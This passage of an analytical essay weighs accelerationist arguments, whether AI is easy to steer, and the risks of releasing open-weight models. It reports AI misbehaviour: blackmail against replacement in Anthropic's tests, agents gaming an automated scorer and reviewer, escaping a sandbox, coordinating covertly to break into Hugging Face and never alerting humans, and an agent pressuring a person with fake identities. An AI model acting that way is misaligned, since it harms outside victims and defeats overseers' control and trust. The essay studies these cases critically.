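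By 2026 Andreessen was following AI's progress in hacking. That April he posted the single word "Co-sign" to endorse a message by the investor David Sacks about OpenAI's GPT-5.5-cyber, which Sacks likened to Anthropic's Mythos for its ability to automate cyber work. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has also moved away from the view that no new laws are needed. According to its *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, the firm's roadmap for federal AI legislation includes a framework for protecting against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. The firm expects both attackers and defenders to work at machine speed, a more cautious forecast than that the world will unquestionably be much safer.

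Andreessen fears China most. He expects its government to use AI to control its own population and to export the system abroad. Patel thinks much of the danger from a Chinese lead would come from China neglecting alignment. It is at least as plausible that China would take alignment seriously, because a government that demands obedience has good reason to want obedient machines. Andreessen's fear doesn't depend on whether China neglects alignment, because he is afraid of an AI that does exactly what the Communist Party tells it to.

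### What a year's delay would cost

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which followed that October, is mostly about technology in general. It mainly adds a moral claim to the argument about AI. Andreessen writes that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so any slowing of it "will cost lives", and that preventing AI that could have saved people is "a form of murder".

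In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, James Pethokoukis asked him to defend that line. Andreessen answered with an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat, that people weigh the effects they see and forget the ones they don't. People hear about the patient whom a new drug kills, but they can't name the patients who died because a drug arrived ten years late. His main example is nuclear power. Richard Nixon called for a thousand American reactors, but Andreessen says the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then approved no new plant for 40 years. Meanwhile, millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and other fuels they burn at home. More American reactors probably wouldn't have put electric stoves in those homes, but Andreessen is right that delay has victims and that a regulator who ignores them will regulate too much.

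Disasters that never happened because of a rule are just as invisible, though, and an honest count has to include both. Suppose that AI medicine would save a million lives a year, so that a year's delay costs a million lives. Suppose also that the delay makes a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people slightly less likely, by an amount *d*. The delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

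*d* × 8,000,000,000 > 1,000,000

which means when *d* is more than 1 in 8,000. If AI would save ten million lives a year, the figure is 1 in 800. A reader who thinks the danger is real, and that a year of work would reduce it even a little, will favor the delay on Andreessen's own principle that unseen deaths count. A reader who thinks the year would be wasted, or that a less careful country would use it to catch up, will not. The charge of murder therefore can't stand on its own. It needs the earlier claim that catastrophe is a superstition.

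The claim about "any" slowing is also too broad. A rule that delayed the release of a model's ability to hack into power stations would cause few deaths among cancer patients.

More broadly, Andreessen objects to the precautionary principle, which holds that nobody should introduce a technology until they have proved it harmless. He told Pethokoukis that this principle would stop everything, because someone can always imagine a harm. People harnessed fire and dealt with its dangers as they arose, and he wants the same attitude to AI: "We are in charge of the tool." His objection to demanding proof of perfect safety is hard to fault, but few of the disputed AI laws demand such proof. Dealing with dangers as they arise also works only if people can still respond after the first serious one.

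In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers a charitable explanation of why Andreessen argues as he does. He suggests that Andreessen sees politics as having only one dial, which sets how much progress a society allows in everything from housing to energy to AI. Admitting that AI might be dangerous turns the whole dial down, and the resulting rules would hold back useful products without guarding against the real danger. It then makes sense to cheer for progress without worrying whether each argument is sound. Mowshowitz thinks the dial partly exists and would turn it up himself, but he objects that only careful, specific measures could prevent a catastrophe and that this style of argument makes them impossible to discuss. He is guessing at Andreessen's reasons, and Andreessen has repeated the claim that AI is just code often enough that he may simply believe it.

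### From heat to free markets

The founding notes by Beff Jezos and bayeslord start with the question of why life exists and move from physics to economics in a few dozen short points.

They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. Some matter steadily receives energy from outside, as the earth does from the sun, and gives it off as heat. England proposed that such matter can drift into arrangements that are good at absorbing and releasing energy, because changes that release a lot of heat are hard to undo. Living things are very good at both, so this might help explain how life began.

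The part about changes being hard to undo follows from an established result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. For a process that releases an amount of heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*,

*P*(forward) / *P*(backward) = exp(*Q* / *kT*)

where *k* is a constant of nature and exp(*x*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. A process that releases ten times *kT* is about 22,000 times as likely as the same process in reverse.

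Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into disorder. The theorem doesn't support this, because its exponential compares a process with its own reversal and doesn't by itself determine which of two different futures will happen. Burning firewood releases a lot of heat, and ashes practically never turn back into logs, but a stack of firewood can sit in a shed for years if nothing sets it alight. To predict what will happen to the firewood, or to a civilization, one also has to know how easily each change gets started. England's proposal is a hypothesis about when a supply of energy overcomes the barriers to starting a change in some systems, and one can't use it to predict whether a law on AI will slow growth.

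Even if a law of physics did favor an outcome, that would not make the outcome good. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that their movement follows the "will of the universe". A reader replied to their notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body decay and feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but the woman would still want someone to treat her.

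Energy use has worked as a rough measure of how well people live, since countries that use more of it tend to be richer and healthier. But it works only while the energy serves people. A solar system full of machines that burned energy for no one's benefit would score higher than any society in history.

### What competition selects for

From physics the notes move to evolution and then to markets. Organisms compete for energy, intelligence helps them find it, and companies and states are larger organisms that do the same. Capitalism sends resources to whichever of these is most useful to civilization, so Beff Jezos and bayeslord call it a form of intelligence. To explain why nobody should interfere with it, they cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links the speed of adaptation to variety. In its simplest form,

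rise in average fitness per generation = variance in fitness / average fitness

If half the bacteria in a colony leave one descendant each and half leave three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average should rise by 0.5. In the next generation, three-quarters of the bacteria belong to the faster strain, and the average is indeed 2.5. If all the bacteria were alike, the average would not rise. The accelerationists infer that regulation slows the progress of civilization because it makes companies and products more alike.

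The theorem is correct, but "fitness" here means only the number of descendants. Tumor cells are fitter than healthy ones in this sense, so the average fitness of a patient's cells rises while the cancer kills the patient. The equivalent for a company is growth, which can come from making a better product, getting customers hooked or shifting costs onto outsiders. *Progress is good* quotes the political scientist Henry Farrell, who made a similar complaint about Andreessen's manifesto. He sees in it a creed that profit and progress are perfectly aligned.

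Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to other people. This is a good reason to want more innovation. It also means that a company deciding whether to release a risky model has a small stake in most of the consequences, since other people would receive nearly all the benefit and may bear nearly all the harm.

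Selection also reduces the variety it depends on. In the bacterial example, the variance falls from 1 to 0.75 after one generation and keeps falling toward zero as the faster strain takes over. The equivalent in a market would be a monopoly, so someone who values variety for Fisher's reasons might want a government to break it up. Andreessen would disagree, because he believes that markets prevent monopolies and that regulation creates them.

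And variety helps a population only if the population survives its experiments. When a startup fails, its rivals learn from the mistake, but if a failed experiment with AI or a virus killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it.

The notes also make a better argument, which doesn't depend on physics. They argue that regulators rely on simple models of a society too complicated to predict, and on information that arrives late and distorted, and that central control fails badly when the people in charge are corrupt. Andreessen makes the first point too, and credits it to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. This is a strong argument against letting one office plan the development of AI. It is weaker against a rule that targets a specific harm to people outside the transaction, such as the victims of a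 cyberattack, because prices carry information about what buyers and sellers want.

### Machines that work for us, or replace us

Andreessen and the accelerationists share this faith in markets, but they disagree about whom the markets should serve. "All the machines work for us," Andreessen writes in the manifesto. He wants to multiply energy use per person a thousandfold, and he hopes for 50 billion people or more. In a June 2026 conversation with Michael Malice, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, he still expected AI to expand what people can do rather than replace them.

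Effective accelerationism, by contrast, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to its founders. They write that some in the movement, including Beff Jezos, are post-humanists who believe that intelligence must move beyond living bodies to reach the stars. They want to hasten this move, and argue that human beings would never have existed if every earlier species had feared its successors.

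That is true, and people can be glad of it, but it didn't benefit the species that died out. It isn't obvious that an earlier hominid should have accepted an argument for its own extinction, even if it would have found the argument persuasive.

Mowshowitz describes a more sympathetic version, held by the economist Robin Hanson, who expects machines very different from us to replace biological humans, regards those machines as our descendants, and thinks the alternative is worse. Our great-great-grandchildren will probably reject many of our values whatever we do, and few people would prevent their birth for that reason. But children don't normally displace everyone alive, and most of the people the machines would displace have not agreed to it.

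Even someone who would welcome such heirs needs them to have lives worth living. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which think but feel nothing, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They give no evidence that consciousness helps anything compete. If consciousness takes energy and doesn't improve performance, competition would remove it.

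The notes contain nothing about how to steer an AI system, and little about misuse beyond a general trust that society will adapt. An accelerationist could add that customers avoid software they can't control, so competition will select for AI that obeys. This resembles Zuckerberg's argument from mass adoption, and it also fails for faults that customers don't notice or that harm other people. It would also be hard to reconcile with the hope that intelligence will leave humanity behind.

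Proof that an AI system had goals of its own would refute Andreessen's essay, and he would have to explain why people should build such systems anyway. Beff Jezos could welcome the same proof.

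## Is it true that AI has no goals of its own, or is easy to steer?

People who say AI's goals are nothing to fear may mean that AI has no desires because it is not alive, that it acts only on the goals a user gives it, or that training can easily give it whatever goals its makers want. Andreessen mixes such ideas in his essay for a16z, where he writes within a few sentences that AI wants nothing, isn't alive and is "controlled by people".

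Even if AI has no desires, it could still do things nobody asked for, just as the Chernobyl reactor melted down though its builders didn't want it to. Knowing that a system has no desires also doesn't help a developer estimate how much work it will take to make the system behave.

An advocate can't consistently claim both that AI acts only on its user's goals and that developers can train it to have any goals they like. When a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, it is acting on a goal that its developer chose and its user would like to remove.

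### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, made the argument from biology better than Andreessen did. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because evolution happened to give humans both.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook that October. He argued that a robot with a goal it can't achieve while switched off has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't value its own life. Suppose that fetching coffee earns a robot 1 point, and that someone will switch it off on the way with probability *p* unless it disables its off switch. The robot can expect 1 − *p* points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 point if it disables it, so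 disabling the switch scores higher for any *p* above 0.

LeCun thought that only an incompetent designer would stop there. The designer can subtract a penalty *c* for disabling the switch, so that doing so earns 1 − *c*, and the robot will leave the switch alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. If the robot finds another objectionable way to get the coffee, the designer can penalize that too. This is a good answer for any harm that designers foresee, or can tolerate happening once.

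But LeCun was describing a different kind of AI from the models people now download. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed an AI that would predict the consequences of its actions and choose those that best met its objectives, with the most basic objectives fixed in a component that learning could not alter. Today's language models have no such component. Any aims they have come from training and are stored in the same weights as everything else they learned. LeCun has called these models uncontrollable, which is one reason he wants to replace them, so his confidence that designers can build in objectives does not support releasing a language model.

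### Full access to the machine

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended today's methods of controlling AI in a November 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". In his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the researcher Steven Byrnes noted that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes is much more pessimistic, but he was glad they argued about substance.

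Belrose and Pope point out that parents, teachers and police influence people fairly well without being able to see inside their heads. AI developers can read every number inside a model, calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the output, and make the changes that bring it closer to what they want. They also choose what the model learns from, and can test copies of it in thousands of invented situations before release. A model has little room to plot under those conditions. A secret plot would also take up part of the network that could be doing useful work, so Belrose and Pope expect training to remove it.

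People who argue that AI is easy to steer count even jailbreaks as evidence. They argue that when a user tricks a model into breaking its developer's rules, a human still controls the model, though it is now the user rather than the developer.

Pope had already argued against a common reason for pessimism in an essay that won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy. *The conscience of AI*, Oregon State University's profile of him, says he argued against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable and departs from human values. Pessimists often point to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use contraception. Pope replied that evolution shaped only the rough design of the brain and left each brain to learn the rest during its lifetime, whereas developers adjust the finished network directly and so have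 much finer control than evolution did.

That is a real advantage, but it depends on what the developers measure. Training strengthens whatever raises a model's score. It would remove secret plotting that wasted capacity, but it would also strengthen any cheating that raised the score undetected. Being able to see every weight doesn't help much, because nobody can yet reliably tell honest work from cheating by looking at billions of numbers.

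One participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* was also very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people, and worried only about AI far smarter than that. Most of the evidence since 2023 concerns the models this participant was optimistic about.

### What a thousand dollars of training can fix

The best evidence that steering is cheap comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which used AI agents as alignment researchers. The agents worked on ten known faults, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small open model, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt got about half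 an hour on one high-end chip. A run lasted at most 48 hours and each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a team of five cost less than $1,000, excluding hardware.

The agents saw their scores on three to five public tests but never the test questions, and the researchers kept one more test hidden from them. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behavior, the trained models did better on almost every fault. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

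Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing it tested, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

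A trial on a much stronger model may matter more. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

These results partly support Belrose and Pope, but much of each fault can remain after mitigation. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. All ten faults also had good tests already. If a fault is new, or too rare for anyone to have measured, the agents have no score to improve.

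The automated researchers were not fully steerable. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the automated reviewer that checked their plans. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts, and none of them produced any of the reported methods.

Much alignment research ends in a judgment that no test can score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that if labs hand this research to AI, it could contain a systematic error that neither people nor AI notice. A lab would then become confident that a model is safe when it isn't. This could happen even if every AI involved was trying to help.

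### Teaching more than the lesson

A small amount of training on one task can also make a model misbehave on others. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published "Emergent Misalignment", for which they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code and not mentioning the problem. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

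Two comparison models help to explain this. One learned from secure code and stayed normal. The other learned from the insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for insecure code to use in a security class, and it stayed normal too. Apparently the original model generalized from examples of quietly working against the user, not from the insecure code itself.

Nobody chose that behavior, but calling it a goal is a stretch, since a model that gives alarming answers one time in five doesn't obviously have a stable aim. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo the damage, so Belrose and Pope could fairly cite the episode as evidence that models respond readily to training. But training can also teach models things their trainers never intended. A small company that adapts a downloaded model to its own needs might change much more than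 it meant to, and it would find out only if it checked.

### Orders that conflict

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of how AI agents act when their instructions conflict with a later decision by the people in charge. It gave 16 models from several companies jobs at fictional firms and access to the firms' email. In the best-known scenario, Anthropic instructed the model to promote American competitiveness. The model then read emails showing that an executive with different priorities was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

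This result shows that an agent can act against its operator to pursue an old instruction after the operator has changed course. It doesn't show that the models had goals of their own, since the researchers had assigned the goal. But some models also resorted to blackmail when their goals matched the company's and they only faced replacement, which is harder to trace to anything they had been told. When there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement, the models almost never resorted to blackmail. Explicit instructions against such behavior made it rarer but didn't stop it.

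Anthropic had designed the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way to succeed, and had made the affair hard for the model to miss. At the time, Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. A contrived scenario can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

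### The break-ins of 2026

A year later, agents did real damage. In July 2026 OpenAI had tens of thousands of them attempt ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do, but it intended the agents to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online anyway, compromised parts of the company's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face.

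OpenAI let METR, an outside organization that studies dangerous AI behavior, read the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what the agents were trying to do. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave each other messages on a system OpenAI provided for installing software, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

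Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't let the agents break in. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they hadn't earned, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped that Hugging Face's private files would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

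METR analyzed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when recruitment was at its peak. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. They generally understood that Hugging Face was off limits. One described the attack as "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it considered the plan manipulative. But in about 1,300 records, METR found no agent that tried to alert a human and at most six that considered it. METR had to rely on AI for most of the reading, so its counts are approximate.

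In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot. A commenter there suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task. That explains a lot of what happened, but the agents pursued a passing score by almost any means, even though the task was to use one particular flaw and their instructions ruled out other methods.

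OpenAI found that attempts to cheat in similar ways had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. This is the weak point in Belrose and Pope's argument about secret plots, because here cheating earned reward. An aim that emerged from training without anyone choosing it, and that hundreds of agents shared, comes close to being the AI's own goal.

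Some agents even gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the experiment. One agreed to a test after a coordinator asked whether it would accept "permadeath". OpenAI suspects that training the agents to work in teams led to their habit of communicating secretly. The sacrifices could lend LeCun some support, since machines that volunteer to crash don't seem to have acquired a survival instinct, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face.

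OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organization. Claude had been assigned to break into another machine and find a flag in a fictional scenario, but it reached real targets by accident. All three Claude models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that Claude had goals of its own, though a mistake like this can do as much harm as a bad motive.

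Anthropic's tests ran at Irregular, a contractor that also tests models for OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration there had let its models reach the internet too. In August, Meta disclosed a similar case, which Ortutay (2026) covered for the Associated Press in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during a hacking test at Irregular for giving its model internet access, which the model used to exploit a weakness in another company's service. The misconfiguration explains how the model got online, but the case's resemblance to Anthropic's or OpenAI's depends on whether the model knew it was attacking a real company.

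Ortutay also described an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute that was not caused by a misconfiguration. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access and turned off their makers' filters to measure their full hacking ability. Without being asked to, one agent invented online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code.

### From hacking tests to ordinary use

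In all of the 2026 cases, people had asked an AI to hack something, often with safeguards off, so the cases are little evidence of how an assistant behaves when it drafts letters. OpenAI later measured how often its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

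Those protections don't come with downloaded weights, so a test with the safeguards off is better evidence of how open models behave in ordinary use than of how ChatGPT does. A careful hospital would write its own instructions and limit what the model could access. But those limits could still fail, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an enclosure that the company had tested.

Some evidence comes from outside hacking tests. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is tiny compared with the number of tasks people give AI every day. It covers only the cases METR knows about, so nobody can calculate a rate from it, and METR wants companies to start tracking such incidents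 systematically.

AI may well have no desires. Nothing in these experiments or incidents shows otherwise, and none of the harm required AI to have any. The claim that AI acts only on goals a user gives it fairly describes most everyday use, but the Hugging Face attack shows that it does not always hold. Advocates who need it to hold for powerful agents, as Zuckerberg does when he promises everyone an agent that shares their goals, have to rely on training to make it true.

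Cheap training works best on faults that someone has noticed and can measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI's models learned to cheat more. Researchers have known about this sort of cheating for a decade, and OpenAI had invested heavily in preventing it. After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI moved staff to safety work and paused its largest planned training run. Advocates can point out that OpenAI presents this as its own decision, which suggests that companies will pay for alignment without a law to make them. But OpenAI took these steps only after the break-in, and it called their cost significant.

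## If anyone can steer a downloaded model, who gains more from its release?

If training can cheaply make a model do whatever its user asks, engineers and thieves both get a dependable assistant. This removes the danger of losing control of the model, but users can disable a downloaded model's safeguards, so something else has to prevent misuse.

The danger grows with what the model can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider a future AI that is better than people at every kind of intellectual work. A would-be dictator couldn't use such a system to seize power if it ignored his orders, so he would need one that is at least fairly well aligned with him. They think that alignment techniques could in principle avoid helping people like him, but that many current ones plausibly do help. A model trained to refuse him would be safer only as long as he couldn't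 get the weights and retrain it.

The philosopher Inchul Yum went further in 2024, arguing that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe. Kirk-Giannini replied in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that many of the harms Yum listed, such as surveillance, would happen whether or not anyone solved alignment. Kirk-Giannini also argued that Yum had left out the catastrophe alignment is supposed to prevent, humanity losing control of AI. An advocate of open weights can therefore admit that obedient models help criminals and still want models to be obedient.

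Steerability may even help defenders more than attackers. An attacker can use a tool that fails nine times in ten, because he can try it on many networks, but an engineer can't risk using it on a hospital's servers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that unreliability keeps defenders from fully trusting AI in the systems attackers are most likely to target. Better steering would reduce that problem, but we still wouldn't know how many attackers had gained a tool they lacked before.

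### More dangerous than what?

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar concluded in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that society has to prepare for a world in which unaligned models exist. Alignment training stops a chatbot from insulting an unsuspecting user, but a scammer with a small budget can get around it. They would rather protect attackers' targets, such as social media and software. If they are right, the case for releasing a model depends on how much it adds to the abilities of attackers and defenders.

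The standard measure of what attackers gain from a release is marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing it. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

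They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made it much easier for non-experts to depict a particular person and good defenses were hard to find.

The verdict on software flaws dates from February 2024. Kapoor and colleagues said it depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the balance between attackers and defenders not changing dramatically as models improved. Those assumptions need to be checked again before the verdict is applied to the models of 2026.

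The choice of baseline matters too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai developed with the safety organization Concordia AI, compares a new release with the best closed models. It recommends the most intensive testing and an outside audit if the new model exceeds them, and only light checks if it falls well below them.

But a company watches over a closed model, so an open model of equal ability can still add risk. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower limits on dangerous capabilities for open models. They point out that an open release reaches everyone, from people who rely on ready-made tools to teams with the resources of an AI company, and that the developer can't choose who gets access.

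### The people who gain most

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. The dispute at the time was over GPT-2, a text generator whose full weights OpenAI had held back for most of 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the vendor time to fix them.

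For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe list two main factors: whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they are able to use it. The same two factors apply to defenders, along with three more:

- how many additional people will work on a defense once they know about the problem
- whether an effective defense exists
- how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it

Software flaws rate well on this list because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks rate badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Habits can be even harder to change. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that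 publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, though they did not weigh its other benefits.

Some researchers expected the biggest gains to go to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the published knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who is in this zone depends on what a developer publishes. A scientific idea helps experts most, while weights help people who could never have afforded to train a model.

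If a model is easy to steer, its release also helps less skilled attackers. A person who once had to understand a hacking technique to use it can ask an obedient agent for the result. The more accurate the advocates' assumption that alignment is easy, the more attackers a release can help, and the more their case depends on their other assumption, that defense wins.

Advocates often answer that someone else will publish a similar model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If five labs have equally dangerous models and each expects the other four to publish, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no danger, and all five will publish.

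An American company can reply that holding back its own weights won't stop Moonshot AI or Z.ai from releasing theirs. That is a fair reply when the company is predicting the effect of its own release. It is a much weaker objection to an international agreement, which would aim to change what the other companies do. A law that binds only American labs is a harder case because it would change only some of the releases.

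### A worked example

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare how long attackers and defenders wait for a substitute when a lab withholds a dangerous model. Sophisticated attackers may steal the model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders often have fewer ways to get a substitute. If these attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, the average wait is about 13 months for the attackers and 17 for the defenders.

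If a group finds substitutes at rate *λ*, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is exp(−*λt*). Publishing the model gives it to the whole group at once, so the release adds

*q* × exp(−*λt*)

to the group's expected capability at that date, where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. With *q* set to 1 for everyone and a horizon of one year, the release adds:

- exp(−0.95) = 0.39 for sophisticated attackers
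- exp(−0.70) = 0.50 for defenders
- nearly 1 for opportunists, who would not have found a substitute but can use a free download

The first two figures favor the advocates, because withholding the model holds back defenders more than the most capable attackers. The third makes release much harder to justify. Suppose capability is equally harmful in any attacker's hands, and the release causes no irreversible losses. If a unit of defense is worth *v* units of offense, the release reduces harm only when

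0.50 × *v* > 0.39 + 1

which means when *v* is more than about 2.8.

Commey chose the rates for illustration, not from data, so 2.8 does not describe any real model. The calculation is more useful for seeing which disagreements matter. If every sophisticated attacker already has the model, as Andreessen assumed China did when he said its spies had penetrated the American labs, the 0.39 becomes zero, but a unit of defense must still be worth two units of offense.

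The result is more sensitive to how much harm the opportunists do. If they do 11% as much harm with the model as sophisticated attackers do, *v* needs to be only about 1. An advocate therefore strengthens their case more by showing that opportunists will do little damage than by showing that hostile states already have the technology.

In this example, release looks even worse after three years. Most defenders would have found a substitute by then anyway, so the release adds only 0.12 for them but still nearly 1 for the opportunists, and the required value of *v* rises to 8.6. This result depends on the opportunists never finding a substitute, which is hard to believe if foreign labs keep publishing models that anyone can download. If opportunists find substitutes as quickly as defenders do, the required *v* after one year falls from 2.8 to 1.8.

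A release can also help sophisticated attackers more than defenders. Commey gives an example where defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and sophisticated attackers at only 0.2. The release then adds 0.82 for the attackers and 0.22 for the defenders. This could happen if closed companies readily served hospitals and software maintainers while protecting their weights from theft. The argument that withholding hurts defenders most is therefore partly a claim that closed companies are bad at serving defenders and protecting their weights.

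### The exchange rate between attack and defense

Commey writes the offense-defense balance as a ratio,

*ω* = *α* / *β*

where *α* is the harm that a unit of attackers' capability causes and *β* is the harm that a unit of defenders' capability prevents. A larger *ω* is worse for defenders. If all attackers are equally harmful, as in the example, *ω* is 1/*v*, and the release pays only when *ω* is below about 0.36.

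*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect a high ratio in computer security. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker needs only a working exploit, and can sometimes get one by studying the patch. The paper analyzes this race as a game in which one lab decides when each side gets a new AI model. If both sides get it at the same time, the defender gains no head start and can end up worse off than before. Defenders benefit when they have a better model than the attackers.

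Their analysis leaves out the possibility that attackers find a substitute on their own while the lab waits, which is Commey's main concern. It also treats the defender as a single player the lab can choose to supply, so it can't show what happens to the thousands of small organizations a lab would overlook. Together, the two analyses suggest that the value of a delay depends on whether it slows attackers without slowing defenders.

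### Four ways to release a model

A lab has more choices than publishing the weights or keeping them secret forever. Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, where the lab or another gatekeeper decides who may use the model
- a defender-first window, where selected defenders get the model before the public does
- open weights with default safeguards
- open weights with minimal restrictions

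This fuller comparison adds factors that the one-year example leaves out. Open release brings ordinary benefits such as privacy and competition, and many independent defenders can protect software that a few large ones would miss. Commey also counts a one-time penalty against open release, because nobody can recall the weights. He changes the starting values too, making the model slightly more useful to sophisticated attackers (*q* = 1.10) than to defenders (0.95).

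He then compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, varying thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Net welfare at Commey's starting values | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

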